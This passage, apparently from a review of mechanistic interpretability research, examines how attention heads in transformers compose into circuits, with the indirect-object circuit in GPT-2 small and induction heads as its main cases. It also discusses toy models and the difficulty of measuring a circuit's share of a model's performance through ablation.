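The object being given often caused the error. For example, the circuit could give the wrong name after "gave a bone to". Replacing the information about the object with information about "a snack" corrected 107 of the 137 errors, but holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed undid 68 of these corrections. A smaller group of errors depended on the keys that the name movers read at the indirect object. Five first-layer heads at that position change these keys, and restoring the original keys reproduced 35 errors. The original circuit has the right overall structure for most sentences, but it omits inputs that sometimes decide the answer.

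The circuit also leaves the MLP layers unexplained. Removing the first one made the model give the wrong name a higher logit, while removing any other single one had little effect. But removing all the MLP layers after the first also put the wrong name ahead, with a logit difference of −1.1, so these later layers are necessary as a group. The chain has four heads, but the signal may also pass through MLP layers between them, so its length in layers is unknown.

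### Backup name movers

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, even though they have the largest direct effect on the right answer. Other heads in the last three layers had begun to contribute more. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest effects that did not already belong to another class, and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to the subject. The researchers suggested that the model developed backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

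The backups are only part of the explanation. The negative name movers also became less negative after the removal, and head 10.7, one of them, even began to favour the right name. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied this response in more detail in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They gradually replaced the signals of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 with those from a sentence in which the two names were swapped, rather than deleting the heads. They then measured how the contributions of ten heads in the last two layers changed.

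As the name movers' signal for the right name weakened and then reversed, seven of the ten heads changed roughly linearly in the opposite direction, supporting that name more or opposing it less. This relationship already exists in the intact model, so Ahmad and colleagues argue that removing the name movers reduces an opposition that is always present, rather than activating spare heads. The effect was largest in head 10.7, at seven times the next largest.

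Comparing the weights suggests that the later heads read the name movers' output through their queries, which is another case of Q-composition and extends the sequence beyond the four-head chain. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, seems to depend on the name movers largely through 10.7. If both accounts are right, a signal can pass through six heads in series, from a previous-token head to 11.10, although the last two mostly make the right answer less likely. The evidence covers only ten heads, and the straight-line pattern does not hold for larger changes.

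### The circuit in other models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. Using path patching, they again traced the circuit back from the logits to mover heads, from the movers' queries to three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, and from the inhibition heads' values to induction and duplicate-token heads. The order and types of composition were the same as in GPT-2 small. The published results don't trace the circuit further back, so they confirm the last three stages of the chain more directly than the link from previous-token heads to induction heads.

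The main difference in GPT-2 medium was a negative mover head, 19.1. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the probability of the right answer. Head 19.1 instead attends to the second occurrence of the subject and lowers the probability of that name, which helps the model predict the indirect object. It had the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head.

Models of the same size can also differ in how many heads carry the answer at the end. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design, trained from different random starting points. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated, and swapped the outputs of selected heads at the last token. In GPT-2 small, swapping three heads reversed the answer in more than 90% of the pairs, while no single head or pair of heads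 was enough. In each of the other five models, exactly one pair of heads was enough. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so accuracy does not determine the number of heads. These numbers do not measure the length of the chain, because the swapped outputs already include whatever earlier heads contributed.

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the link between inhibition heads and mover heads works outside the original task. They gave GPT-2 medium short descriptions of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 were also among the most important for identifying indirect objects. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, and the model answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly.

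The researchers then forced the three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and to 93.7% when they also did this with head 19.1. Head 19.1 lowers the probability of the wrong colours directly, so its share of the gain is little evidence of composition. The inhibition heads worked mainly through the movers, which attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer.

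## Does indirect-object identification itself need a chain?

GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with a chain of up to four heads, but a shallower solution might also work. To see how small a model could solve the task, Adhikari trained tiny attention-only models from scratch on a simplified version of it. A single layer with two heads solved it perfectly, even though heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output and so cannot form a chain.

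### Two heads side by side

Each input in this version has five tokens: a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them, and a second marker. At the second marker, the model must predict the name that occurred only once. For "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". Six names make 30 ordered pairs, and either name can be repeated, so there are 60 sequences. The models have a residual stream of only eight dimensions and no MLP layers or normalization.

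A simple scoring rule shows why one layer can suffice. Each of the first two names gets one point, and the name in third place loses one:

| Sequence | John | Mary | Any other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary John | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| John Mary Mary | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The unrepeated name always has the higher score. One head can add the points by attending equally to the first two names and copying both. Another can subtract by attending to the third name and lowering its logit. The residual stream adds the two outputs, so neither head depends on the other's result. The heads that Adhikari trained work somewhat differently from this simplified illustration.

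A single head has trouble with the rule because it applies the same OV matrix at every position. Suppose it copies every name with equal strength and gives the three places fixed attention weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. It needs w₂ > w₁ + w₃ to predict "Mary" after "John Mary John", and w₁ > w₂ + w₃ to predict "John" after "John Mary Mary". Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 2w₃, which is impossible because attention weights are never negative. Lowering the names' logits doesn't help either, since names that never appeared would then score at least as high as the right one.

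At best, such a head can ignore the third name and leave the first two tied. Adhikari's one-head model did roughly this, attending about equally to the first two names and giving each a probability of about 50%. It had as many parameters as the two-head model, whose heads were half as wide, so a lack of parameters does not explain the failure.

*Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for a related task. The input is two names, the number 1 or 2, and a fixed final token, and the model must output the first name if the number is 1 and the second if it is 2. If the same two names can appear in either order, a single attention-only layer can always be right with two heads but not with one, however wide or precise that head is. With six names paired in every possible order, one head can reach at most 75% accuracy,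 according to the paper's formula.

However, the proof does not extend to indirect-object identification. If every name had a separate embedding for each position, one head could add the first two names and subtract the third. This doesn't work in the task with numbers, because the number doesn't identify a name to subtract. The finding that one head fails at indirect-object identification is therefore an experimental result about a particular small model.

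### What the two trained heads do

In the two-head model, the first head matches the illustration: it splits its attention between the first two names and copies both. Adhikari compared each head's output with combinations of the two names' embeddings. The first head's output was closest to their sum, and the second head's was closest to the right name minus the wrong one. Together they give

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

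The second head both raises the right name and lowers the wrong one, whereas in the illustration it only subtracts. The heads' roles are approximately separate, because the second head's output also points partly along the sum.

On average, the second head gave about half its attention to the third name and most of the rest to the unrepeated name. Despite this pattern, the head cannot search for the unrepeated name, because the query always comes from the same marker and each key depends on only one token and its position. The score for "Mary" in second place is therefore the same whether "John" or "Mary" comes third.

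A fixed preference among the names could produce the same averages. Suppose the head favours "Mary" over "John" and, less strongly, third place over the first two. After "John Mary John", it attends to the only "Mary", which is the unrepeated name. After "Mary John Mary", it attends to the "Mary" in third place. Averaged over many pairs, half the attention falls on the third place and half on the unrepeated name. The position of the favoured name also indicates whether it is the repeated one, so the head's values can make the output depend on which name is repeated. Adhikari did not test this explanation.

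Without positional embeddings, the two-head model's accuracy was only about 70%. The task can be solved without knowing the order of the names, because the right answer is the only name that occurs once. But without positions, the model cannot add points at one position and subtract them at another.

Adhikari relates the result to an earlier argument that an attention layer can do more than add up skip-trigrams, which are rules linking an earlier token and the current one to a likely next token. Skip-trigrams that ignore position cannot solve this task, because a name that appears twice gets double the points. The scoring rule above works because its skip-trigrams take position into account.

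### A chain for a task that doesn't need one

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. The first head gathered information at the third name, and the second head read it from there. The model could have used the one-layer solution instead, with each layer writing to its own half of the residual stream.

Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, keys or values, one at a time, to find out how the heads were connected. Accuracy dropped by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. These measurements point to composition through queries and values, although Adhikari's published abstract attributes it mainly to queries and keys. GPT-2 small also uses query and value composition in the last two links of its chain.

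The drops in accuracy may overstate how much information each connection carries. Choosing between the two names at random would give 50% accuracy, so a fall to nearly zero means that the cut pushed the model toward wrong answers. Subtracting the first layer's output can do this by giving the second head inputs unlike any it received in training.

Even so, the model came to rely on a chain for a task that one layer can do. Adhikari suggests that training may produce composition more easily than two separate subspaces. The evidence is weak, since the one-layer model with two heads also learned the task perfectly.

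### Why adding points fails for induction

In the scoring rule, the points that a token gives depend only on the token and its place. Induction depends on which token stood next to which, as these four texts show:

| Text | Next token |
|---|---|
| Mrs Figg met Mr Dursley. Mrs | Figg |
| Mr Figg met Mrs Dursley. Mrs | Dursley |
| Mrs Dursley met Mr Figg. Mrs | Dursley |
| Mr Dursley met Mrs Figg. Mrs | Figg |

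Taken together, the first and last texts have the same tokens in the same places as the middle two. Any system of points must therefore give "Figg" the same total lead over "Dursley" in both pairs. But "Figg" should score higher than "Dursley" in both texts of one pair and lower in both texts of the other. More heads don't help as long as their attention depends only on position, because their outputs still add up to points of this kind.

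A one-layer model can get around this with the softmax, since attention to one token leaves less for the others. If the first title is "Mr", one head could give it nearly all its attention and write nothing. If the first title is "Mrs", the head could attend to the surname after it and copy that. A second head could treat the second title and surname in the same way. Only the head for the surname after "Mrs" would write anything, so the two heads would get all four texts right.

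This solution needs a separate head for every place where a match might occur. Other one-layer solutions may use their heads more efficiently, but Sanford and colleagues proved that any one-layer solution must grow in size as the text gets longer.

Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, tested the importance of neighbouring tokens more directly. Their input is a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the model must output the matching value. "Key" and "value" here mean entries in a dictionary, not the vectors inside a head. In one version, each pair shares a single position. In the other, the value comes in the position after its key, as in induction.

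When pairs share a position, one layer can solve the task with one head, four dimensions and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size N. Hampe and colleagues proved that when pairs occupy neighbouring positions, a one-layer model needs the product of its number of heads, dimension and precision to be at least (N log N)/3. A two-layer model with one head per layer needs only seven dimensions and a precision that again grows with log N.

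They also trained one-layer models with a single head. With 100 pairs from a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, models with at least 16 dimensions reached over 99% accuracy when each pair occupied a single position. When each pair was split across positions, no model exceeded 0.6%, although picking one of the listed values at random would give about 1%. Accuracy on split pairs reached 22% even with 10 pairs from a vocabulary of 20.

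Putting both tokens in one position has the same effect as a previous-token head, so the comparison isolates the step that induction heads get from an earlier layer. It doesn't show how much a one-layer model could achieve with more heads.

### From six names to natural text

Adhikari shows that two heads in one layer can solve a very restricted task. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the model got its perfect score on sequences it had already seen. The names also have fixed positions, and with one extra word at the start, the method in the illustration would subtract points from the wrong name. In natural text, a model also has to recognize which words are names and use its heads for many other purposes. Adhikari leaves open how complex the text must become before two heads in one layer are no longer enough.

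Varying the positions may not be enough to make a chain necessary. Suppose one head attends equally to every name and copies them all, while another attends to the most recent name and subtracts 1 from its score. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first head gives "Mary" a score of 1/3 and "John" 2/3. The second head lowers "John" to −1/3, so "Mary" has the higher score.

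On paper, this rule would work for all 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used, because the last name mentioned is always the subject. It would do badly in ordinary text whenever the most recent name is the right one to predict. But it means that GPT-2 small's success on these templates is not evidence that they require four heads in series.

Adhikari suggests that the chain is longer because training on many tasks at once produces more complex circuits than any one task needs. GPT-2 small may also reuse heads, such as its induction heads, that it developed for other purposes. The experiments on the small models don't test either idea, because those models learned only one task.

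### Three senses of "requires composition"

The claim that a behaviour requires composition can mean three different things:

- **The task needs a chain:** no shallow model of reasonable size can do it.
- **The model uses a chain:** a particular trained model does the task by having later heads build on earlier ones.
- **The model depends on the chain:** that model would fail if someone cut the connection.

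The size limit in the first definition is essential because without it, hardly any finite task would need a second layer. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a single attention layer with 2ⁿ heads can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits. For 20 bits, that is about a million heads.

| | Induction | Indirect-object identification |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task need a chain? | Yes for sufficiently long texts; not proved at ordinary model sizes | No in the six-name version; unsettled for natural text |
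| Does the trained model use one? | Yes in the two-layer models that researchers have taken apart | Yes in GPT-2 small and Adhikari's two-layer model; no in the one-layer model |
| Does the model depend on it? | The matching does, but other mechanisms can also predict some repeated words | Yes in Adhikari's two-layer model; in GPT-2 small, it depends on which link one cuts |

A model can use a chain even when the task doesn't need one, as Adhikari's two-layer model does. A model may also be able to do without a chain it uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. Even if each circuit is a chain, cutting only one has no effect.

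In GPT-2 small, the effect of an intervention depends on where in the circuit it is made. Removing the name movers barely lowered the logit difference, while inverting the signals of the S-inhibition heads, one step earlier, reversed the answer. With the name movers removed, the S-inhibition heads still work and backup heads can copy the name, so the small drop does not show that the model can do without a chain.

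The two experiments also differ in what they replace the original signal with. An inverted signal points to the wrong name, so the reversal shows that the answer responds to this link. It doesn't measure how well the model would do if the link carried no information.

The most direct evidence that induction depends on a chain is the "Aunt Sally" experiment by Kamath and colleagues, in which changing the keys at "Sally" was enough to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from predicting the right name. A model may still predict some repeated words by parroting, which doesn't need a chain.

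## How can a composed circuit matter when its average share is small?

Cutting a link between two heads can change a model's answer, yet some measurements of whole models suggest that combinations of heads contribute little. Both results can be right, because a circuit's apparent share of a model's performance depends on how researchers measure it. The two-layer model in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads is an example.

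### Testing all the two-head terms at once

Elhage and colleagues at first ignored the two-head terms in this model's path expansion because they had seen no significant V-composition between its heads. But a two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has 144 such terms, and they could matter together even if none matters alone. The researchers could not check this by switching the terms off, because the model never computes them separately.

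They therefore used a method they call term importance analysis, which limits the number of heads that a signal can pass through:

1. Run the model normally and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the recorded patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the recorded patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss.
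4. Repeat step 3 until the signal can pass through a head in every layer.

The second run adds nothing to the residual stream after the embeddings, so its prediction comes from the direct path alone. It saves the head outputs, which are P₁XW₁ for a first-layer head and P₂XW₂ for a second-layer head. The third run adds these to the stream, so its prediction contains the direct path and all the single-head terms. The second-layer head's input now includes the first-layer head's output, so the second-layer head produces P₂(X + P₁XW₁)W₂. The fourth run adds this result, which brings in the two-head term P₂P₁XW₁W₂U and restores the full model.

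The fall in loss between the second and third runs is the marginal effect of the single-head terms, and the fall between the third and fourth is that of the two-head terms. Each extra layer requires one more run, so the analysis would take 14 runs for an attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads, even though that model has 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion.

In the two-layer model, the two-head terms had only a small marginal effect. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer, deserved the most attention. The software bug that distorted their diagram of composition scores did not affect this analysis. They caution that two-head terms may matter more in larger models, and they stress that the result does not measure the effects of Q- and K-composition.

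### How frozen attention shortens a path

The second-layer heads include the induction heads. The previous-token head was working normally in the first run, so an induction head's recorded attention pattern already puts weight on the right token. The analysis therefore counts the benefit of induction in the single-head terms, even though the previous-token head made the pattern possible.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* shows how much this can change a result. The experiment used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each input contained two images, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again. The model had to give that image's label. There were five possible labels, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time, or 50% if it came from the two labels in the input. The full model was right 99.99% of the time.

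The researchers removed the outputs of first-layer heads while holding parts of the second layer at their normal values. When they kept both the attention patterns and the value vectors of the second layer, removing all eight first-layer heads left the accuracy at 99.98%. These heads therefore contribute almost nothing to the answer directly. The accuracy changed much more when the second layer had to recompute its values or its patterns:

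| Second layer | All eight first-layer heads removed | Three previous-token heads removed | Other five heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns kept, values recomputed | 55% | 99.85% | 34.27% |
| Values kept, patterns recomputed | 11% | 69.87% | 99.32% |

Removing the previous-token heads reduced performance by 0.14 percentage points when attention was frozen and by 30 points when it was not. The other five heads show the opposite pattern because they mainly affect the values. The model therefore also relies on V-composition, unlike the one Elhage and colleagues analysed, so even among two-layer models the two-head terms do not always have a small share.

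In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects, freezing attention should likewise hide the effect of the three heads that come before the name mover. This is an inference from the circuit published by Wang and colleagues, who did not run a term importance analysis. When they tested whether name movers copy names, they took the name's vector from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. The name was already available there, so a name mover with its attention frozen on "Mary" could still copy the right name without the three earlier heads.

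Kamath and colleagues encountered the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, the model has to choose the year the Second World War ended from options A, B and C, which are 1776, 1945 and 1865. Their earlier method, which froze attention, traced the answer "B" straight back to the letter B in the list. That is correct but doesn't explain why the model chose B. With the newer method, they found heads that attend to an option because its keys contain features for a correct answer. They tested this by weakening these features at option B, strengthening them at another option, and checking how the answer changed. They write that the missing information about attention made the graphs from their earlier method useless for many prompts.

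Even when attention is allowed to vary, a gradient-based measurement can miss how much a head depends on earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues note that an induction head that attends confidently to one token has a nearly saturated softmax, so a tiny change in the key hardly affects its attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the matching token has an attention score of 12 and 99 other tokens have scores of 0. The match receives 99.9% of the attention. If its score dropped to 0, its share would fall to 1%, but extrapolating from the gradient gives a fall of less than 1 percentage point. The gradient shares that Veit and colleagues measured in image networks therefore cannot show how much a head like this depends on the layer before it.

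### Averages over tokens

Researchers usually report loss as an average over all the tokens in a large body of text, often in units called nats. An improvement of 2 nats means that the right token becomes about 7.4 times as likely. In an invented example, a circuit improves the loss by 2 nats on 5% of tokens and has no effect on the rest. The average improvement is

0.05 × 2 = 0.1 nats

A component that makes every correct token about 10% more likely can have the same average effect as a circuit that decides the answer in one case out of twenty, so we can't tell them apart from the average alone.

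Gains and losses also partly cancel in an average. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* compares a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the short stage of training in which induction heads form. The model became much better at predicting "leys", the last token of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. But it became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first occurrence of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before and the model predicted it again. To continue the invented example, if a circuit reduced the loss by 2 nats on 5% of tokens and increased it by 2 nats on another 2.5%, the average improvement would be only 0.05 nats, even though the circuit strongly affected 7.5% of the predictions.

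Induction heads affect enough tokens that the average loss curve shows a visible bump when they form. The paper notes that many other abilities, such as arithmetic, would hardly show up in an average over so many tokens. The circuit for indirect objects is probably closer to arithmetic, because few tokens in ordinary text require it.

Averaging over positions can cause a similar problem. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticizes automated circuit searches that treat a head as equally important at every position in a text. In the sentence about Mary and John, an induction head supplies the position signal only at the second "John", and an S-inhibition head at the final "to" reads it from there. A method that ignores positions can miss such interactions, so the paper proposes assessing each connection separately at different positions.

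### Parts that work only together

Suppose a model has two parts that are useless alone but improve its loss by 1 nat together. These numbers are also invented:

| Working parts | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3 |
| Only the first | 3 |
| Only the second | 3 |
| Both | 2 |

Removing either part from the complete model raises the loss from 2 to 3 nats. Measured by removal, then, each part accounts for the whole 1-nat benefit, and their shares add up to 200%. Adding either part to a model that has neither changes nothing, so measured by addition, each part accounts for none of the benefit. Both measurements are accurate, but neither can show that the benefit requires both parts together.

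A previous-token head and an induction head that relies on it are close to this case. Computing single-head terms with frozen attention gives a third answer, in which the induction head accounts for the entire nat.

Interactions occur even inside one attention score, such as the one that two separate matches raised in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt from Kamath and colleagues. The contributions to the score simply add, but softmax makes their effects on attention depend on each other. If each match adds 4 to the score and 99 other tokens score 0 (invented numbers again), the token's share of the attention changes as follows:

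| Matches | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| One | 4 | 36% |
| Both | 8 | 97% |

Whichever match comes first adds 35 percentage points and the other adds 61, so how the 96 points are divided between them depends on the order or on a convention.

Taylor's ten-term expansion of two layers shows such combinations explicitly, but the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of layers. Taylor therefore thinks this kind of expansion is useful only if relatively few terms, preferably the simple ones, account for most of the model's behavior, and says researchers have to check this by experiment.

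MLP layers add interactions that are harder to separate. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* gives two examples of how removing a head can mislead when its output passes through an MLP layer. If the MLP uses information from two heads but works reasonably well with either one, removing one understates that head's importance. Removing a head could also shift the MLP's inputs enough to disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role in the task, and the measured loss would then overstate the head's importance.

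### Compensation

A model can also compensate for a missing head. In an invented example, a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and later heads add 2.4 more than usual when it is absent. Removing the head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.6, a fifth of what the head contributed. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small offset most of the loss from removing the name movers in this way.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study from DeepMind, describes the same behaviour between whole attention layers. When the researchers removed one layer of heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. They compared two measures of a layer's importance: its direct contribution to the logits in the intact model, and the change in the output when they removed it. The correlation was much weaker than they expected. In the invented example, the head's direct contribution would be 3, and the change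 after removing it would be 0.6.

Compensation also affected the "Aunt Sally" experiment. Kamath and colleagues could stop the model from predicting "Sally" by altering fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to, but they did not investigate this in detail. Freezing attention helped here because they froze only the heads they were not testing.

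When several heads do the same job in parallel, removing one can have little effect even if no later component compensates for the loss. In the model trained on images and labels, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and removing any other single induction head had almost no effect. But the strongest head still reached about 98% accuracy with the rest of the second layer removed, and the other seven together did about as well without it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* warns that researchers who only remove heads one at a time may wrongly conclude that a head does not perform a function.

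Removing one previous-token head at a time was also misleading, because only one of the three seemed to have a strong effect. The researchers then kept a single head in each layer and tested every pair, with the second layer's values held at normal. The best pair reached 90% accuracy, and each of the three previous-token heads worked with at least one induction head. Removing heads one at a time didn't show that the connections were many-to-many.

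Layer normalization can have a similar effect. In an extreme case, two heads write the same vector and nothing else is in the stream. Removing one head halves the vector, but normalization scales it back to its former size, so the logits do not change. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* mentions this rescaling as one reason removing single heads can hide their importance.

### Prompts chosen to need the circuit

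The opposite error is to test a circuit only on text where it is useful. The indirect-object circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but only on sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates. In a later comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Chris Olah notes that the analysis of this circuit covers a narrow range of text. As a hypothetical example, if such sentences supplied one token in 10,000 and the circuit improved the loss by 3 nats on each of those tokens, its average contribution would be 0.0003 nats. A circuit can therefore provide almost all of a model's performance on a task but almost none of its performance on ordinary text.

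A narrow test can also mislead researchers about what the heads do. Kamath and colleagues label each head by its role on the prompt they are studying, but do not expect that to be its only role elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that redundancy is also more likely on a restricted set of sentences. Training is unlikely to favour two identical parts, but parts with different functions across all text could overlap on one task. Luger and colleagues built their visualization tool partly to address this problem by showing when a head is active across the full range of data.

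Control sentences can show whether a connection is specific to the task. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses 100 examples to rank the earlier heads in GPT-2 small by how strongly they compose with a later head. Among the heads that feed a name mover, the highest-ranked S-inhibition head had a median rank of 4, and the method found one every time. Among those that feed an induction head, the highest-ranked previous-token head also had a median rank of 4, and the method found one 98% of the time. These results support the published chain.

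When the ranking included the heads in the model's first layer, two duplicate-token heads took the top two places almost every time. But they did the same in control sentences with three different names. These two heads write at every position, so their high rank does not show that they help detect the repeated name. Without the control, a reader could easily have mistaken their rank for evidence of a connection specific to indirect objects.

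### A fairer measurement

A fair test of a composed circuit has to cut the link between the heads and let the attention patterns change. Removing a whole previous-token head is not enough, because that also removes its contributions to other heads and to the logits. Path patching can replace only the part of its output that reaches an induction head's keys, and the induction head then computes a new attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of term importance analysis could also isolate Q- or K-composition. Adhikari made similar cuts in a two-layer model, separately for queries, keys and values.

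The measured effect of cutting a link also depends on what replaces its signal. Term importance analysis substitutes zeros, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. Substituting the signal's average over suitable texts, or the signal from another text, removes the relevant information with less disruption. Researchers also need to cut links separately and together, because links can interact or replace one another.

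To detect compensation, they can run the test twice, once with all later heads free to respond and once with the heads outside the circuit held at their normal outputs. The heads inside the circuit have to stay free, or the test would block the rest of the chain. The text should be ordinary text, and the results should include individual tokens as well as the average. With invented numbers, the results for one link might look like this:

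| Heads outside the circuit | Rise in loss on the affected 5% of tokens | Average rise over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free to respond | 0.8 nats | 0.04 nats |
| Held at normal outputs | 2 nats | 0.1 nats |

In this example, the link provides 2 nats on the 5% of tokens that need it, and other heads can replace 1.2 of those nats. Reporting only the average of 0.04 nats would make the link look negligible, while reporting only the 2 nats would hide how few tokens need the link and how much other heads can compensate.

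## How much of a model's behaviour depends on induction heads?

Most experiments on larger models remove whole induction heads instead of cutting single links between heads. The damage depends on what the model has to do, because repeating a random sequence, picking up a task from examples and predicting ordinary text rely on induction heads to very different degrees. All three can involve in-context learning, which means using earlier text to make better predictions without changing the model's weights.

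### A sudden change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed in 2022 that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. It measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, the same score as in the smeared-key experiment. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify the language and the type of document, so the score mostly reflects how much the next 450 tokens improve the model's predictions. A score of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

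The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. The score was below 0.15 nats until the models had seen about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. The final value was similar in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed over the same period, which the researchers call a phase change. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their scores stayed low.

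The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement, since other things could have changed at the same time. The results with smeared keys make a causal link more likely. But the in-context learning score could stay at 0.4 while the model changed how it used the context, so the researchers consider their argument stronger for the phase change itself than for the end of training.

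They also removed heads from small models one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, because the score is a difference between two losses. If a model gets worse at predicting tokens without the context, the context can help with more tokens.

The researchers had no such results for their largest models, where the number of heads and the cost of each run are both much greater. They graded their evidence accordingly:

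| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another attended to earlier lines that followed the same template as the current one, even when the words differed, and gave about 65% of its attention to the right places. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but they don't show how much the model relies on them.

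### Copying random sequences

Induction heads matter most when a model has to repeat text that it could not otherwise predict. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gave GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower the loss was on the copy. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest induction heads (3.5% of the model's 144 heads) with their averages removed 60.8% of this reduction.

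Wang also used the weights to sort the heads into groups with strong connections. Removing the 30-head group that contained all five induction heads destroyed 94.7% of the gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of the same size in the same layers. Wang attributes the difference between 60.8% and 94.7% to redundancy, because the other heads in the group had little effect individually. Some of them may also supply the induction heads' inputs, and removing the whole group cannot separate that effect from redundancy.

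Larger models show a similar dependence. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words, then repeated the middle word. They measured the probability the models gave to the word that had followed it in the list. The table compares the instruction-tuned models after the strongest induction head, and then the strongest 100, were removed. A hundred heads is roughly 10–15% of each model's total.

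| Model | Probability with 1 head removed | Probability with 100 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.42% | 0.02% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07% | 0.06% |

Llama barely favoured the next word to begin with, so that word's probability had little room to fall. Removing 100 random heads usually raised the probability, so the drops in the other models are not a general effect of removing heads. All the probabilities are low because one repeated word is weak evidence that the whole list is about to repeat.

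In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model also did much worse but stayed above chance.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the top induction head from Pythia-70m lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. A large drop after removing induction heads therefore does not mean that they produce the behaviour alone.

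Models can also copy meaningful text by another route. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning. In Llama 2 7B, removing the strongest token induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words and give synonyms. Removing concept induction heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy English words after either removal, because either route was enough.

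When 32 token induction heads were removed, about 3% of all attention heads, the model tended to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. Llama 3 8B, for example, rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression with the same purpose. The two routes, copying exact tokens and copying meaning, were less distinct in Pythia-6.9B.

### Learning a task from examples

In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several solved examples of a task, followed by a new case. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested how much this ability depends on induction heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by how strongly each one showed the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. For comparison, they did the same to random heads in the same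 layers.

One task was to label a sequence of four letters "Foo" if they alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In other tasks, the label depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The accuracies below are percentages. Guessing would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
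|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters, 10 examples: Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Alternating letters, 10 examples: InternLM2 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples: Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
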